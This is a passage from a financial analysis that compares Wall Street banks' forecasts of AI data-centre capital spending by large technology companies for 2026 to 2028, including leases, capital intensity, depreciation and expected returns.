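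The Nvidia projections behind the $7.6 trillion date from 3 March, eight weeks before the April results. By November, Goldman's economists put worldwide AI investment in 2026 at $1.1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). That is over 40% more than the scenario's figure for that year. Lee and Greenbaum also expected changes in memory prices to make only a modest difference to the total, because they thought manufacturers would expand and prices would return to normal. If memory, a main cause of the April increases, stays expensive for several years, the $7.6 trillion will be too low even if the industry builds exactly what the scenario describes.

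## Morgan Stanley: $805 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027

Morgan Stanley published its own forecast, whereas Goldman's strategists mostly reported other analysts' estimates for 2026. The forecast covered the same five companies, which Blockport's *Hyperscaler AI Capex Could Add Up to 3% to U.S. GDP* lists as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Morgan Stanley raised its figures for both 2026 and 2027 after the April results.

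| | Before the April results | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 capex | $765 billion | $805 billion | +$40 billion (5%) |
| 2027 capex | $951 billion | $1,116 billion | +$165 billion (17%) |
| Growth in 2027 | 24% | 39% | |

About four-fifths of the added $205 billion, or $165 billion, fell in 2027. Of that, $50 billion came from the higher 2026 figure, which would have raised 2027 to about $1 trillion even if the bank had kept growth at 24%. The other $115 billion came from expecting faster growth.

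The bank had little room to change its 2026 forecast. The four largest companies had just announced plans to spend up to $725 billion, a third of the year was over, and memory was so scarce that a company wanting to spend more would have had trouble finding equipment to buy. A Morgan Stanley chart from after the results puts 2026 capex at $190 billion for Microsoft, matching the company's own figure, and $51 billion for Oracle. Adding Oracle's $51 billion to the four companies' maximum of $725 billion gives $776 billion, only $29 billion less than the bank's $805 billion forecast. The companies had given no figures for 2027, so analysts could raise their estimates as far as they thought demand justified.

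The chart's totals differ slightly, at $788 billion for 2026 and $1.12 trillion for 2027, and use Oracle's fiscal years. Microsoft's capex rises to $276 billion in 2027 and Oracle's doubles to $102 billion. Together, the two companies account for about 40% of the group's growth that year.

### How the 2026 forecast got to $805 billion

In May 2025, Morgan Stanley expected the five companies to spend $430 billion in 2026. Its forecast for the year was $570 billion in January 2026 and about $740 billion in February, when companies were announcing their plans for the year. If the January figure covers the same companies, the February revision accounted for about $170 billion of the $235 billion rise between January and the end of April, leaving about $65 billion for the April revision.

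The forecast for 2027 moved further, from $486 billion in May 2025 to more than double that a year later. Wallstreetcn's *More intense than the Internet bubble!* (2026) reports that Todd Castagno, who leads the bank's accounting research, and his team found that capex forecasts had risen in steps instead of gradually, as managers updated their expansion plans. After a revision this large, the forecast of $1.116 trillion could easily be too low again, and there is little reason to trust its last digits.

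Spending of $805 billion would add less than 1.2 percentage points to American economic growth in 2026. Growth depends on the increase in spending over the previous year, which was about $370 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. The contribution is smaller than that because the companies import much of their equipment and build some of their data centres abroad. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the numbers implied a boost of about 2.5 percentage points, but that is the total spending as a share of a $32 trillion economy.

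### From $1.1 trillion to $1.64 trillion

By November, Morgan Stanley's headline figure for 2027 was almost 50% higher, but the bank had also begun to count more companies and more kinds of spending.

| Published | 2027 forecast | Companies | Leases added separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April results | $951 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | No |
| After the April results | $1.116 trillion | The same five | No |
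| July | About $1.2 trillion | Five, probably the same | No |
| 15 October | $1.58 trillion | The same five, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius | Yes, $195 billion |
| 8 November | $1.641 trillion | Eight, probably the same as in October | Probably |

In July, the bank raised its 2027 forecast by 9% and its 2028 forecast by 10%, to about $1.4 trillion. 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元* reported that the main causes were a rise of about 20% in the cost of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and data centres now taking three years to build.

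The GPU price alone could explain most of the increase. In the October forecast, about 44% of the spending goes to Nvidia, the largest GPU maker. A 20% price rise on that share adds between seven and nine percent to the total, depending on whether the 44% was measured before or after the rise. Longer construction times also move spending earlier without adding to it, since companies have to start paying in 2027 for buildings that won't open until 2029 or 2030.

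In May, the bank had described the boom as driven more by volume than by price, according to FXStreet's *Morgan stanley*, a rewrite of its commentary. That may still be true of the whole increase since 2025, because Morgan Stanley expected the companies' computing capacity to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120 gigawatts in 2028, and higher prices cannot account for that growth. But they do explain a large part of the forecast revisions since April.

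钛媒体 listed SpaceX among the five companies in July and left out Oracle. Two weeks later, Morgan Stanley's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* (2026) gave the same totals for "the five largest U.S. technology companies", without naming them. The totals fit a group that includes Oracle well. Raising the totals in the earlier chart by 9% and 10% gives $1.22 trillion and $1.42 trillion, and the page's "nearly $800 billion" for 2026 matches the chart's $788 billion. This isn't proof, because replacing Oracle with SpaceX would give much the same total if the bank expected the two to spend similar amounts. Either way, the 9% and 10% are changes to forecasts for the same list of companies, so the July rise reflects higher forecast spending, not the inclusion of more companies.

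Morgan Stanley also tracks worldwide cloud spending, and its figures from that summer are separate from the five-company series. 东方财富网's *大摩：全球云资本开支2027年料激增29%* (2026) reported that the consensus for worldwide spending was $1.2 trillion in 2027, with $1.4 trillion possible. Growth of 29% to $1.2 trillion implies about $930 billion in 2026, well above the bank's forecast for the five companies. The five-company series also includes a figure of $1.4 trillion, but for 2028.

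A team under Nicholas Lentini produced the October forecast and tried to trace each dollar of spending to the company that receives it. The team added SpaceX and two smaller firms that rent out AI computers, CoreWeave and Nebius. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Morgan Stanley's favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion* that the team also added data-centre leases, which it called "synthetic capex".

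The forecast rose by about $380 billion between July and October. Leases account for $195 billion of that and CoreWeave for $47 billion, so at least 60% of the rise comes from counting more companies and types of spending. The remaining $140 billion or so covers SpaceX, Nebius and any higher spending by the original five companies. SpaceX's share is probably large, because in the bank's model SpaceX and Amazon's AWS together provide 54% of what Nvidia earns from hyperscalers in 2027.

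Insider Monkey and 东方财富网 both covered the November forecast. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion on AI* (2026) gives it as $1.641 trillion for eight companies, although the headline mentions four. The bank presented this as an unchanged outlook, so the figure very likely includes leases. Otherwise, the forecast for the eight companies' cash spending would have risen 18% from $1.39 trillion in just over three weeks. If the count is the same, the 2027 forecast rose by about $60 billion and the 2028 forecast fell by about $50 billion, to $1.76 trillion.

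The forecast total rose by $690 billion, from $951 billion to $1.641 trillion. About $250 billion of the increase comes from the April and July revisions, which raised expected spending by five companies. Leases and CoreWeave add about $240 billion. The published figures do not fully break down the other $200 billion, although some of it must be SpaceX.

### What could move the forecast again

Morgan Stanley argued that its October numbers might be too low. The team added up the revenue suppliers expected from the build-out and got about $1.7 trillion, compared with $1.58 trillion of spending. Some of the gap comes from timing and from customers outside the eight companies, but 赵 reported that some comes from suppliers' price rises that analysts had not yet included in their capex forecasts. The bank concluded that suppliers' models already implied another increase in those forecasts.

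The bank also argues that Wall Street underestimated spending in four earlier computing cycles (personal computers, the internet, mobile phones and the cloud) by an average of 38%. All four became enormous businesses, so they are a poor sample for judging a boom whose outcome nobody knows.

A shortage of electricity could limit spending. The $1.58 trillion figure is based on the assumption that the companies will switch on every chip they order, but Morgan Stanley's own model projects that American data centres will be short by 32 gigawatts through 2028, a third of the power they need. The companies may keep buying scarce chips before they have the electricity to run them, which would keep capex high for a while. They are unlikely to do so for years, because stored chips lose value without earning any revenue.

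After the midterm elections, investors feared tighter rules for data-centre developers. In its November report, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 20% of American projects due in 2028 might slip to 2029, but argued that this would prolong the growth in spending rather than reduce it (东方财富网, *大摩看好英伟达等科技分区维持资本开支*, 2026).

Even without such delays, the bank expected a sharp slowdown. In the October forecast, spending grows by about 60% in 2027 and 14% in 2028. With the November totals, growth in 2028 is only 7%. Buyers have been ordering early because they expect prices to rise, and they will no longer have that reason once supply catches up. Morgan Stanley pointed to the flash memory market in 2022, when shipments fell by about 5% and prices by 20% to 30%, which together would cut spending by about a quarter to a third. The bank thought investors were underestimating the risk that shipments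 and prices of AI equipment could also fall at the same time.

### How leases add $195 billion

Data-centre leases go through three stages, none of which appears in the accounts as an ordinary purchase. When a company signs a lease on an unfinished building, it owes nothing yet and mentions the commitment only in a footnote. When the developer hands over the building, the company records the right to use it as an asset and the future rent as a liability. No money changes hands, so the cash-flow statement shows no capital purchase. The company then pays rent for many years, and the payments appear as running costs or debt repayment, depending on the type of lease.

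David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at the rating agency Moody's, rejected the idea that the companies were hiding anything. He told Fortune (2026) that "they have not yet received the services to trigger this liability". He and his colleagues still thought the amounts mattered to lenders. In February, the five hyperscalers had $662 billion of leases that had not begun, equal to 113% of their adjusted debt.

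Companies mostly leave leases out of their guidance for a similar reason. Even Microsoft, which counts a finance lease in full when the lease begins, excludes a lease that begins in 2028 from its plan for 2026.

To estimate the missing amount, Morgan Stanley combined the companies' footnotes with its analysts' forecasts of new computing capacity and an estimate of how much leased property each new gigawatt requires. 张雅琦 (2026), in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！*, gives the results for each company, set here beside their total commitments:

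| Company | Leases not begun, February 2026 | Leases not begun, mid-2026 | Lease capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $248 billion | $288 billion | $57.2 billion |
| Microsoft | $155 billion | $329 billion | $45.3 billion |
| Meta | $104 billion | $279 billion | $37.2 billion |
| Amazon | $96 billion | $222 billion with Alphabet | $28.4 billion |
| Alphabet | $59 billion | – | $26.6 billion |
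| Total | $662 billion | $1,118 billion | $194.7 billion |

Oracle has the most lease capex in 2027, although Microsoft has signed more. Oracle had most of its leases in place by February, so its developers have had longer to build. Microsoft's leases are newer, having grown from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to 9fin, a news service for credit investors. 赵 reported that the five companies' total had more than doubled in two quarters, but the February figures imply a rise of 69%.

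The $1.1 trillion is much larger than the capex it will produce because it is the sum of all future rent. Companies record a leased asset at less than the total rent, since accountants discount payments that are years away. For example, a company that rents a building for $100 million a year for 15 years promises to pay $1.5 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it would record an asset of about $970 million. Adding the full $1.1 trillion to a capex forecast would therefore overstate investment, even if every lease began in the same year.

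These commitments are also less certain than money already spent, though a signed lease is harder to abandon than an expansion plan. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* noted that the companies could in theory renegotiate the commitments, and that outsiders don't know exactly when the payments fall due.

Morgan Stanley treats a leased data centre as equivalent to one that a company buys with borrowed money. This is a reasonable way to measure investment, because a data centre needs the same concrete and power equipment whoever owns it. But it could lead to double counting in two ways. Microsoft's capex already includes finance leases, so the bank has to remove them before it adds $45 billion of lease capex. Its description of the other $1.39 trillion as cash spending suggests that it did. Some hyperscalers also rent capacity from firms like CoreWeave. If any of the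 leases cover sites that CoreWeave or Nebius pays for, the $1.58 trillion includes those sites twice, once for the hyperscaler and once for the firm it rents from.

### Capital spending as a share of sales

Leases matter even more when analysts compare the boom with earlier ones. In a February report, Morgan Stanley forecast the five companies' capital intensity:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
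| Capex as a share of sales | 34% | 39% | 37% |
| With finance leases | 38% | 44% | 45% |

Intensity peaked at about 32% during the dot-com boom, when telecom companies were laying fibre-optic cable. Six months earlier, the bank had described AI spending as just below that level. Companies hardly used finance leases in the late 1990s, so the lower row is the fairer comparison with that period. The rows also diverge in 2028, when intensity without leases falls but intensity with them keeps rising.

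These figures are too low after the April revision. The bank raised its 2027 capex forecast by 17%, which would lift capex from 39% of sales to about 46% if its sales forecast had stayed the same. Faster growth at the cloud businesses would lower that share somewhat, but sales forecasts had not kept up with capex forecasts before. In the year to February, analysts added over $310 billion to the five companies' expected 2026 capex and only about $130 billion to their expected revenue.

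The group averages don't show how much the companies differ. Counting leases raises Microsoft's capital intensity from 29% to 43% in the fiscal year to June 2026. For Oracle, which rents all of its data-centre buildings, counting leases raises the figure for the following fiscal year from 119% to 201%, so its investment would be twice its sales.

The average also includes Amazon's shops and Google's advertising, which need fewer new data centres. In *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* (2026), Thomas Shipp and Tucker Beale of LPL Research looked only at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. They used consensus estimates that put capex at these businesses at 104% of revenue in 2026 and 97% in 2027. As a share of revenue, that is about three times what the telecom companies invested at their peak.

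### Depreciation and the return on new capacity

Depreciation on all this equipment will reduce profits for years. Morgan Stanley has warned of more than $520 billion of depreciation over three years. A rough estimate based on the spending that its chart shows for 2026 to 2028 gives almost $700 billion. This estimate assumes that the average purchase enters service halfway through the year and that each $100 of capex then adds $16 of depreciation a year, a rate based on the mix of assets and lifespans that Goldman used in September.

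That calculation leaves out equipment from before 2026, which would raise the total. It also assumes that buildings and servers depreciate before they are finished, and correcting that would lower the total. Even so, the warning does not seem exaggerated for companies that spend as much as the bank expects. Depreciation is also harder to reverse than a spending plan. A company that stops buying servers in 2028 still has to charge the cost of its 2027 servers against profit until about 2032.

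The bank's reply to its own warning is that the new capacity will earn far more than it costs. Lentini's team expected a return on invested capital of 25% to 50%, meaning yearly profit after tax as a share of the money invested. The estimates differ by type of business:

- Renting out GPUs would earn 25% to 40%, with 60% to 70% of the added revenue left as operating profit.
- Selling access to AI models would leave more than 70% of the added revenue as operating profit, and the return could reach 63%.

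Operating profit is calculated after depreciation, so these returns already account for it. Returns can be high even when depreciation is high, provided that customers pay enough and the chips last as long as the bank assumes.

The return depends heavily on rental prices. Suppose a company invests $100 in GPUs to rent out and earns $25 a year after tax, the bottom of the bank's range. That is about $32 before tax at a 21% rate, which requires $53 of revenue at a 60% margin. Costs are $21, including $16 of depreciation. If rental prices fall by 30%, revenue drops to $37 but costs stay the same, so the return halves to about 12%. If prices hold but the chips last three years instead of five, the return falls to about 18%.

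Such a fall in prices is quite possible, because GPU rents are high while computing power is scarce, and the spending is meant to end the scarcity. Morgan Stanley expects demand to exceed supply for years. If it is right, prices would not weaken until after the early years of each chip's life, which matter most to the return.

Other analysts' estimates imply much lower returns than Morgan Stanley's. Shipp and Beale combined the consensus forecasts for the three cloud businesses and found an average return of 16.7% in 2025, falling to 13.9% in 2027 and recovering to 17.1% in 2030. The dip is compatible with Morgan Stanley's estimate, because companies pay for equipment before it earns anything, but the 2030 figure is harder to reconcile with it. With revenue growing 34% a year and somewhat higher margins, a return of 17.1% implies that the businesses will have nearly five times as much capital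 in 2030 as in 2025, about four-fifths of it new. The consensus therefore implies that the new capital earns about 17%. If it earned even 25%, the average would be around 23%.

Part of the difference may come from what each calculation includes. Morgan Stanley estimated the profit from adding capacity. Shipp and Beale measured whole businesses, counting unfinished data centres as capital and a share of Alphabet's central AI research as a cost, both of which a hyperscaler has to pay for. Morgan Stanley's higher estimate is therefore a better guide to whether one more data centre is worth building, and the lower estimate is a better guide to what shareholders will get from the whole programme.

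Shipp and Beale also modelled a case they considered realistic, in which demand disappoints and the companies cut back late. In that case, cloud revenue still grows by 22% a year, but depreciation rises to 43% of revenue by 2030 and the return falls to 8.7%.

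## Bank of America and Evercore: $800 billion to $900 billion in 2026

Bank of America's forecast comes from Vivek Arya's semiconductor team, which mainly covers chip makers rather than their customers. On 29 April, the team raised its forecast for worldwide hyperscale capex in 2026 to more than $800 billion, up 67% on 2025. It forecast more than $1 trillion for 2027, a further rise of about 25%, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2027, AI capital expenditure is expected to reach $1 trillion* (2026).

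"Worldwide" here means five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu). The totals include leases for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

### The revisions from January to April

Edwards (2026), in *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks*, reported the team's January forecast, which was $641 billion for 2026 and $739 billion for 2027. The bank's investment arm gave the steps in between in BofA Securities' *Cloud Capex Preview*, a note from 7 April:

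| Estimate from | 2025 | 2026 | Growth | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $402 billion | $429 billion | 7% | $442 billion | 3% |
| January 2026 | $472 billion | $641 billion | 36% | $739 billion | 15% |
| February 2026 | $478 billion | $748 billion | 56% | $869 billion | 16% |
| 7 April 2026 | $479 billion | $750 billion | 57% | $872 billion | 16% |
| 29 April 2026 | about $479 billion | over $800 billion | 67% | over $1 trillion | about 25% |

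The growth rates show that the team did not widen the scope of its forecast. A forecast of $641 billion with 36% growth implies that the companies spent about $471 billion in 2025, and a forecast of $800 billion with 67% growth implies $479 billion. The companies' final 2025 results account for most of that $8 billion difference. By October, however, the bank put 2025 spending at about $510 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of America Sees Cloud Spending Near $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), so the $1 trillion it then expected for 2026 probably covers more companies or more kinds of spending.

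About two thirds of the rise in the 2026 forecast since January came in February, when the companies first announced their plans for the year. The 2027 forecast rose by about $130 billion in each of the two earnings seasons. In February, it rose mainly because the 2026 forecast was higher, as the team still expected growth of about 16% in 2027. In April, the team also expected faster growth. At 16% growth, spending of $800 billion in 2026 would lead to about $930 billion in 2027, so at least $70 billion of the April increase comes from the faster growth expected in 2027.

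Before the April results, these totals were largely consensus estimates. BofA Securities described them as a mix of consensus and its own projections, and called the $872 billion for 2027 the consensus. Some news reports wrongly credited the January figures to Bank of America, just as some credited FactSet's consensus to Goldman.

### What the $800 billion contains

Most of the new 2026 figure comes directly from the companies' guidance. The team's total adds up as follows, next to the figures from three weeks earlier:

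| | 7 April | 29 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $153.7 billion | $190 billion | +$36.3 billion |
| Meta | $125.4 billion | $135 billion | +$9.6 billion |
| Alphabet | $178.3 billion | $185 billion | +$6.7 billion |
| Amazon | $197.7 billion | $200 billion | +$2.3 billion |
| Oracle | $59.6 billion | $59.6 billion | none |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | $35.0 billion | about $35 billion | none |
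| Total | $749.7 billion | about $805 billion | about +$55 billion |

The four large American companies account for $710 billion, the midpoint of their plans. Of the remaining $95 billion or so, Oracle spends about $60 billion and the Chinese companies about $35 billion. Bank of America's forecast is higher than the four companies' guidance only because it includes four others. Arya's team did not assume that any company would exceed its plan.

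Morgan Stanley also forecast $805 billion, but for only the five American companies. Bank of America forecast about $770 billion for those five, about $35 billion less.

Microsoft accounts for two thirds of the April change. GMT8 Press put the gap between Microsoft's plan and analysts' expectations at about $24 billion, but the article's own figures, $190 billion and $154 billion, are $36 billion apart, so the 24 is probably a percentage.

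The total excludes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which the research firm TrendForce includes in its own nine-company total (EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026)). It also excludes spending by governments, ordinary businesses, smaller firms that rent out AI computers, and private programmes such as Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. BofA Securities estimated that hyperscalers account for only 60% to 70% of AI capex. On that basis, $800 billion from the eight companies implies worldwide AI capex of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

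### Why chip analysts forecast their customers' spending

Much of what a hyperscaler spends on equipment becomes revenue for the makers of processors, memory and networking gear. An analyst who covers Nvidia can't see its future orders but can see what its largest customers plan to spend. In BofA Securities' *AI 2030*, published in February, Arya's team went from one to the other in three steps:

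1. Without Alphabet, which relies heavily on its own TPU chips, the other seven companies' capex would rise by about $180 billion in 2026.
2. If two thirds of that went on servers, suppliers could sell about $120 billion more in computing chips.
3. Nvidia would get about $110 billion of the extra sales, and the remaining $10 billion to $20 billion would go to its rival AMD and to makers of custom chips other than TPUs.

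The team then raised its forecast for Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2027 from $320 billion to $342 billion.

Treating server spending as chip spending is reasonable, because AI chips and their attached memory make up about 90% of the team's estimate for AI servers. The third step is weaker, because Nvidia also sells to buyers outside the eight-company total. Its sales could grow by $110 billion even if the hyperscalers bought less than the team expected. By the same rule, the extra $55 billion in the April forecast would bring suppliers about $37 billion.

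The calculation also works in reverse. In early April, BofA Securities compared expected capex with expected data-centre sales at Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which designs custom chips with Alphabet and others:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three suppliers' data-centre sales | $235 billion | $438 billion | $613 billion | $760 billion |
| Capex of the eight companies | $479 billion | $750 billion | $872 billion | $942 billion |
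| Sales as a share of capex | 49% | 58% | 70% | 81% |

The eight companies aren't the suppliers' only customers, so the share could exceed 100%. But a rise from half to four fifths in three years is hard to explain unless buyers outside the group grew much faster than the hyperscalers. Otherwise, either the capex forecasts were too low or the sales forecasts were too high. The team called this mismatch a potential risk and estimated that capex might have to exceed $1 trillion in 2027 for every supplier to sell what analysts expected.

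That estimate seems to depend on hyperscalers buying nearly all the extra chips. The team expected the three suppliers' sales to rise by $180 billion to $200 billion in 2027. If the eight companies bought 60% to 70% of the increase, and chips were two thirds of their spending, capex of about $920 billion to $950 billion would cover their purchases.

Three weeks later, the team's forecast for 2027 passed $1 trillion, which lowers the three suppliers' share to about 61%. The lower share makes the forecasts more consistent, but it isn't independent evidence that the companies will spend the money. Arya's team also recommended the shares of all three suppliers, and a higher capex forecast supports those recommendations.

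The team's other evidence for 2027 was of mixed quality. Alphabet had said its spending would rise significantly, and Anthropic had agreed to install 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027. Meta had a deal with AMD for six gigawatts through 2030 but was obliged to take only one gigawatt.

Suppliers' investment can also help predict hyperscaler capex. In January, Arya called the capex plan of TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, "a good leading indicator" because TSMC talks to all the hyperscalers and risks its own money first. TSMC planned to spend 32% more in 2026, close to the 36% growth then expected for the hyperscalers. Edwards also reported that analysts at Wells Fargo, who looked at TSMC's sales, thought hyperscaler capex could grow by 49%. Both indicators correctly pointed to growth, but they were far below the 67% in the April forecast.

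The team's long-range estimates were also too low. In February, it assumed that the five American companies would spend 25% to 30% of their expected 2030 sales on capex, or $800 billion to $960 billion. The April forecast implies that the same companies will reach the top of that range in 2027. In May, the team raised its 2030 estimate for the AI data-centre systems market from $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion, according to MT Newswires' *US Semiconductor Sector Set for AI-Driven Acceleration, BofA Says* (2026).

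The higher forecast also weakens the team's earlier view of free cash flow. On 7 April it thought free cash flow would stay tight through 2028 but could recover to 5% to 10% of sales over the next few years. It expected the eight companies to generate $974 billion of operating cash flow in 2027, which would have left $102 billion after capex of $872 billion. With capex of $1 trillion, they would be $26 billion short unless operating cash flow also beat expectations.

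### Price and volume

Higher prices and larger orders both raise suppliers' revenue, but only larger orders add computing power. In another April report, posted on the Chinese research-report site 发现报告, Arya's team used this distinction to test a forecast for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside AI chips.

The chip designer Arm expected the market for these processors to grow from about $25 billion to $30 billion in 2025 to about $50 billion in 2026. But a memory shortage was limiting unit growth to 10% to 15%, so the average price would have to rise by 60% to 70% to reach that figure. The team thought a price increase of 20% to 25% was more realistic. If units rise by 13% and prices by 22%, sales rise by 38% (1.13 × 1.22 = 1.38), which gives a market of $35 billion to $40 billion.

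Even this split is imprecise, because the team expected prices to rise as each processor gained more cores, the units that do the calculating. A buyer who pays 22% more for a chip with more cores gets more computing, unlike one who pays 22% more because memory is scarce. A rise in the average price can include both kinds of increase.

In the February forecasts, the growth in AI chip sales came more from volume than from price. BofA Securities expected sales to rise 98% in 2026, from $189 billion to $373 billion. It expected suppliers to provide chips for 17.4 gigawatts of data centres, up 74% from 10 gigawatts in 2025, while the cost of chips per gigawatt rose only 14%. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so computing power grows faster than capacity measured in gigawatts.

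In the April revision, by contrast, higher component prices could explain most of the $36 billion the team added to its Microsoft forecast. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its plan to them, though analysts may have already allowed for some of the price rise. If the other seven companies faced the same proportional increase, about 13% of the $805 billion would come from higher prices. At the old prices, the eight companies would spend about $700 billion, 46% more than in 2025 instead of 68%. The true figure is probably between the two, since Amazon had secured much of its memory early.

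Memory prices have a large effect on AI spending. In February the team estimated that memory would account for $204 billion of the $518 billion that buyers worldwide would spend on AI data-centre systems in 2026. A further 25% rise in memory prices would add $51 billion to that total. If the eight companies paid 60% to 70% of the increase, their capex would rise by $31 billion to $36 billion for the same number of servers.

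Chip makers can make the increase in buyers' capex larger by raising prices more than their own memory costs rise. Arya's team expected them to pass on higher memory costs and keep their profit margins. Nvidia has a gross margin of about 75%, so a $100 product costs about $25 to make. If memory then costs $1 more, Nvidia has to charge $4 more to keep the same margin, unless it saves money elsewhere. If it charges only $1 more, it makes the same profit in dollars but its margin falls slightly.

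The team therefore read Microsoft's $25 billion as good news, a sign that makers of processors and networking equipment could raise their prices without losing orders. It is less good for Microsoft's shareholders, because the company pays $25 billion more for the same equipment.

### Evercore and the $900 billion

CNBC reported on 30 April that analysts now expected $800 billion to $900 billion of capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Evercore, an American investment bank, was the other firm forecasting more than $1 trillion for 2027, according to Briefs.co's *Wall Street Now Sees Big Tech AI Spending Top $1 Trillion* (2026).

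The low end of the 2026 range comes from Bank of America, whose forecasts for eight companies add up to about $805 billion. The source of the $900 billion figure is unclear. Briefs.co credits the whole range to Bank of America, while Particle.news' *Wall Street Lifts AI Capex Outlook to $1 Trillion* credits it to analysts in general. None of the coverage gives a separate 2026 figure for Evercore, so attributing the $900 billion to Evercore would be a guess.

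The growth rate doesn't help identify the source. Parameter applied the 67% increase to the whole range, but it fits only the lower end. From a base of $479 billion, spending of $900 billion would be an 88% increase.

To explain their forecast, Evercore's analysts cited strong and growing demand for chips that the hyperscalers design themselves, such as Alphabet's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. They also expected a "CPU renaissance", as AI agents create more work for general-purpose processors.

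Custom chips are weak support for a higher capex forecast because they cost less than Nvidia's. BofA Securities estimated that Nvidia's AI chips cost about $25 billion per gigawatt of data centre in 2026, and Broadcom's custom chips about $15 billion. Capex rises if a hyperscaler adds custom chips to its Nvidia orders, but if it buys them instead of Nvidia's, it spends about $10 billion less on chips per gigawatt. Bank of America's analysts thought most hyperscalers were buying both kinds, which suggests that custom chips add to spending for now.

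A revival in CPU demand would matter to Intel and AMD but would add little to total capex. Bank of America estimates that the whole CPU market will grow by about $10 billion in 2026, while the eight companies' capex will grow by more than $320 billion.

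## Jefferies: two readings of the same spending

The other banks differed mostly over how much the companies would spend, but two researchers at Jefferies, another American investment bank, disagreed about whether the spending would pay off. Christopher Wood, the bank's global head of equity strategy, warned that the companies might be overinvesting. Brent Thill, who analyses technology companies, rejected the bearish view, which is that prices will fall, telling the *Financial Times* that "the bear thesis is garbage".

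### "The mother of all capex cycles"

Wood writes a weekly note to investors called *GREED & fear*, and he titled one issue "The mother of all capex cycles". The issue quotes Microsoft's new $190 billion plan, and the Indian news agency ANI covered it on 1 May, so he finished it within two days of the April results. According to The Tribune's *Tech giants ramp up AI spending, but returns remain uncertain*, he expected the big American technology companies to spend about $700 billion in 2026 and $800 billion in 2027. He put this at about 2% of US GDP and 20% of non-residential fixed investment (business spending on buildings, equipment and software). He expected the spending to take up 92% of the cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2026, up from 41% in 2023.

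The GDP figure is about right, since $700 billion is 2.2% of a $32 trillion economy, but it compares worldwide spending with the American economy alone. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, put spending by all businesses in the United States on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. If Wood's 2.2% all fell within Klein's 2.5%, all other businesses together would have spent only 0.3% of GDP. A good part of the $700 billion must therefore go abroad or to things Klein leaves out, such as land.

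Wood's totals are well below the $800 billion and $1 trillion that other banks forecast, but only some of his figures seem to predate the April increases. The $700 billion figure probably includes those increases. *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (ANI, 2026) reported Jefferies' July estimate of $695 billion in 2026 capex for four companies, excluding Oracle. Subtracting about $51 billion for Oracle from Goldman's 7 May consensus of $755 billion leaves nearly the same total for those four, about $704 billion.

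The $800 billion forecast for 2027 looks older. It implies growth of only 14%, close to the 16% that analysts expected before the April results. By July, Jefferies had raised it to $870 billion, which implies 25% growth. The 92% ratio of spending to operating cash flow is probably old too, since it matches the February consensus that Goldman reported. It also doesn't fit Wood's $700 billion spending total. Together, the two figures imply that these four companies would generate about $761 billion in operating cash flow, slightly more than analysts expected in May from all five. A newer ratio would have strengthened Wood's argument.

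### From cash flow to overinvestment

Wood's first premise is that the spending absorbs nearly all the companies' cash. Epoch AI found that capex at the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by only about 23% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 for the group, in early 2027 for Alphabet and only in 2028 for Microsoft. Alphabet got there sooner, with negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since it went public in 2004, according to *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026).

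Wood's first premise is sound, but a company with excellent projects would also spend all its cash, and Epoch AI found that all five companies were increasingly profitable. His argument therefore also depends on his second premise, that the returns are unproven. Most of his evidence for that in May was about AI developers. OpenAI had missed an internal goal of one billion weekly users and several monthly revenue targets. ChatGPT's share of web traffic had fallen from 77.4% to 56.7%, while Google Gemini's had risen from 6% to 25.5%. Wood also quoted Edison Lee, who leads Jefferies' research on Chinese technology and thought that rising costs meant "sustainable profitability is far away for pure model players", the companies that only develop AI models.

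This evidence is more relevant to OpenAI than to the hyperscalers. ChatGPT lost 21 percentage points, and Gemini, which belongs to one of the four, gained almost as many. But the shift does support Wood's comparison of AI with the airline industry. Many internet businesses have network effects, meaning each new user makes the service more useful to the others, so one company ends up with most of the market. Airlines have to keep buying expensive planes, and their passengers readily switch to a cheaper rival. If people leave ChatGPT for Gemini this easily, AI developers may find it as hard as airlines do to turn heavy investment into high profits.

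Wood thinks the returns, which are still unproven, probably won't be good. In "The mother of all capex cycles", he described the risk as "a sudden realisation by hyperscalers, or investors, that they have over invested". In July, he wrote that his long-term base case had always been "massive capital destruction in the US", with customers moving to cheaper Chinese models, according to Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026). Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, which makes it hard for any developer to charge much.

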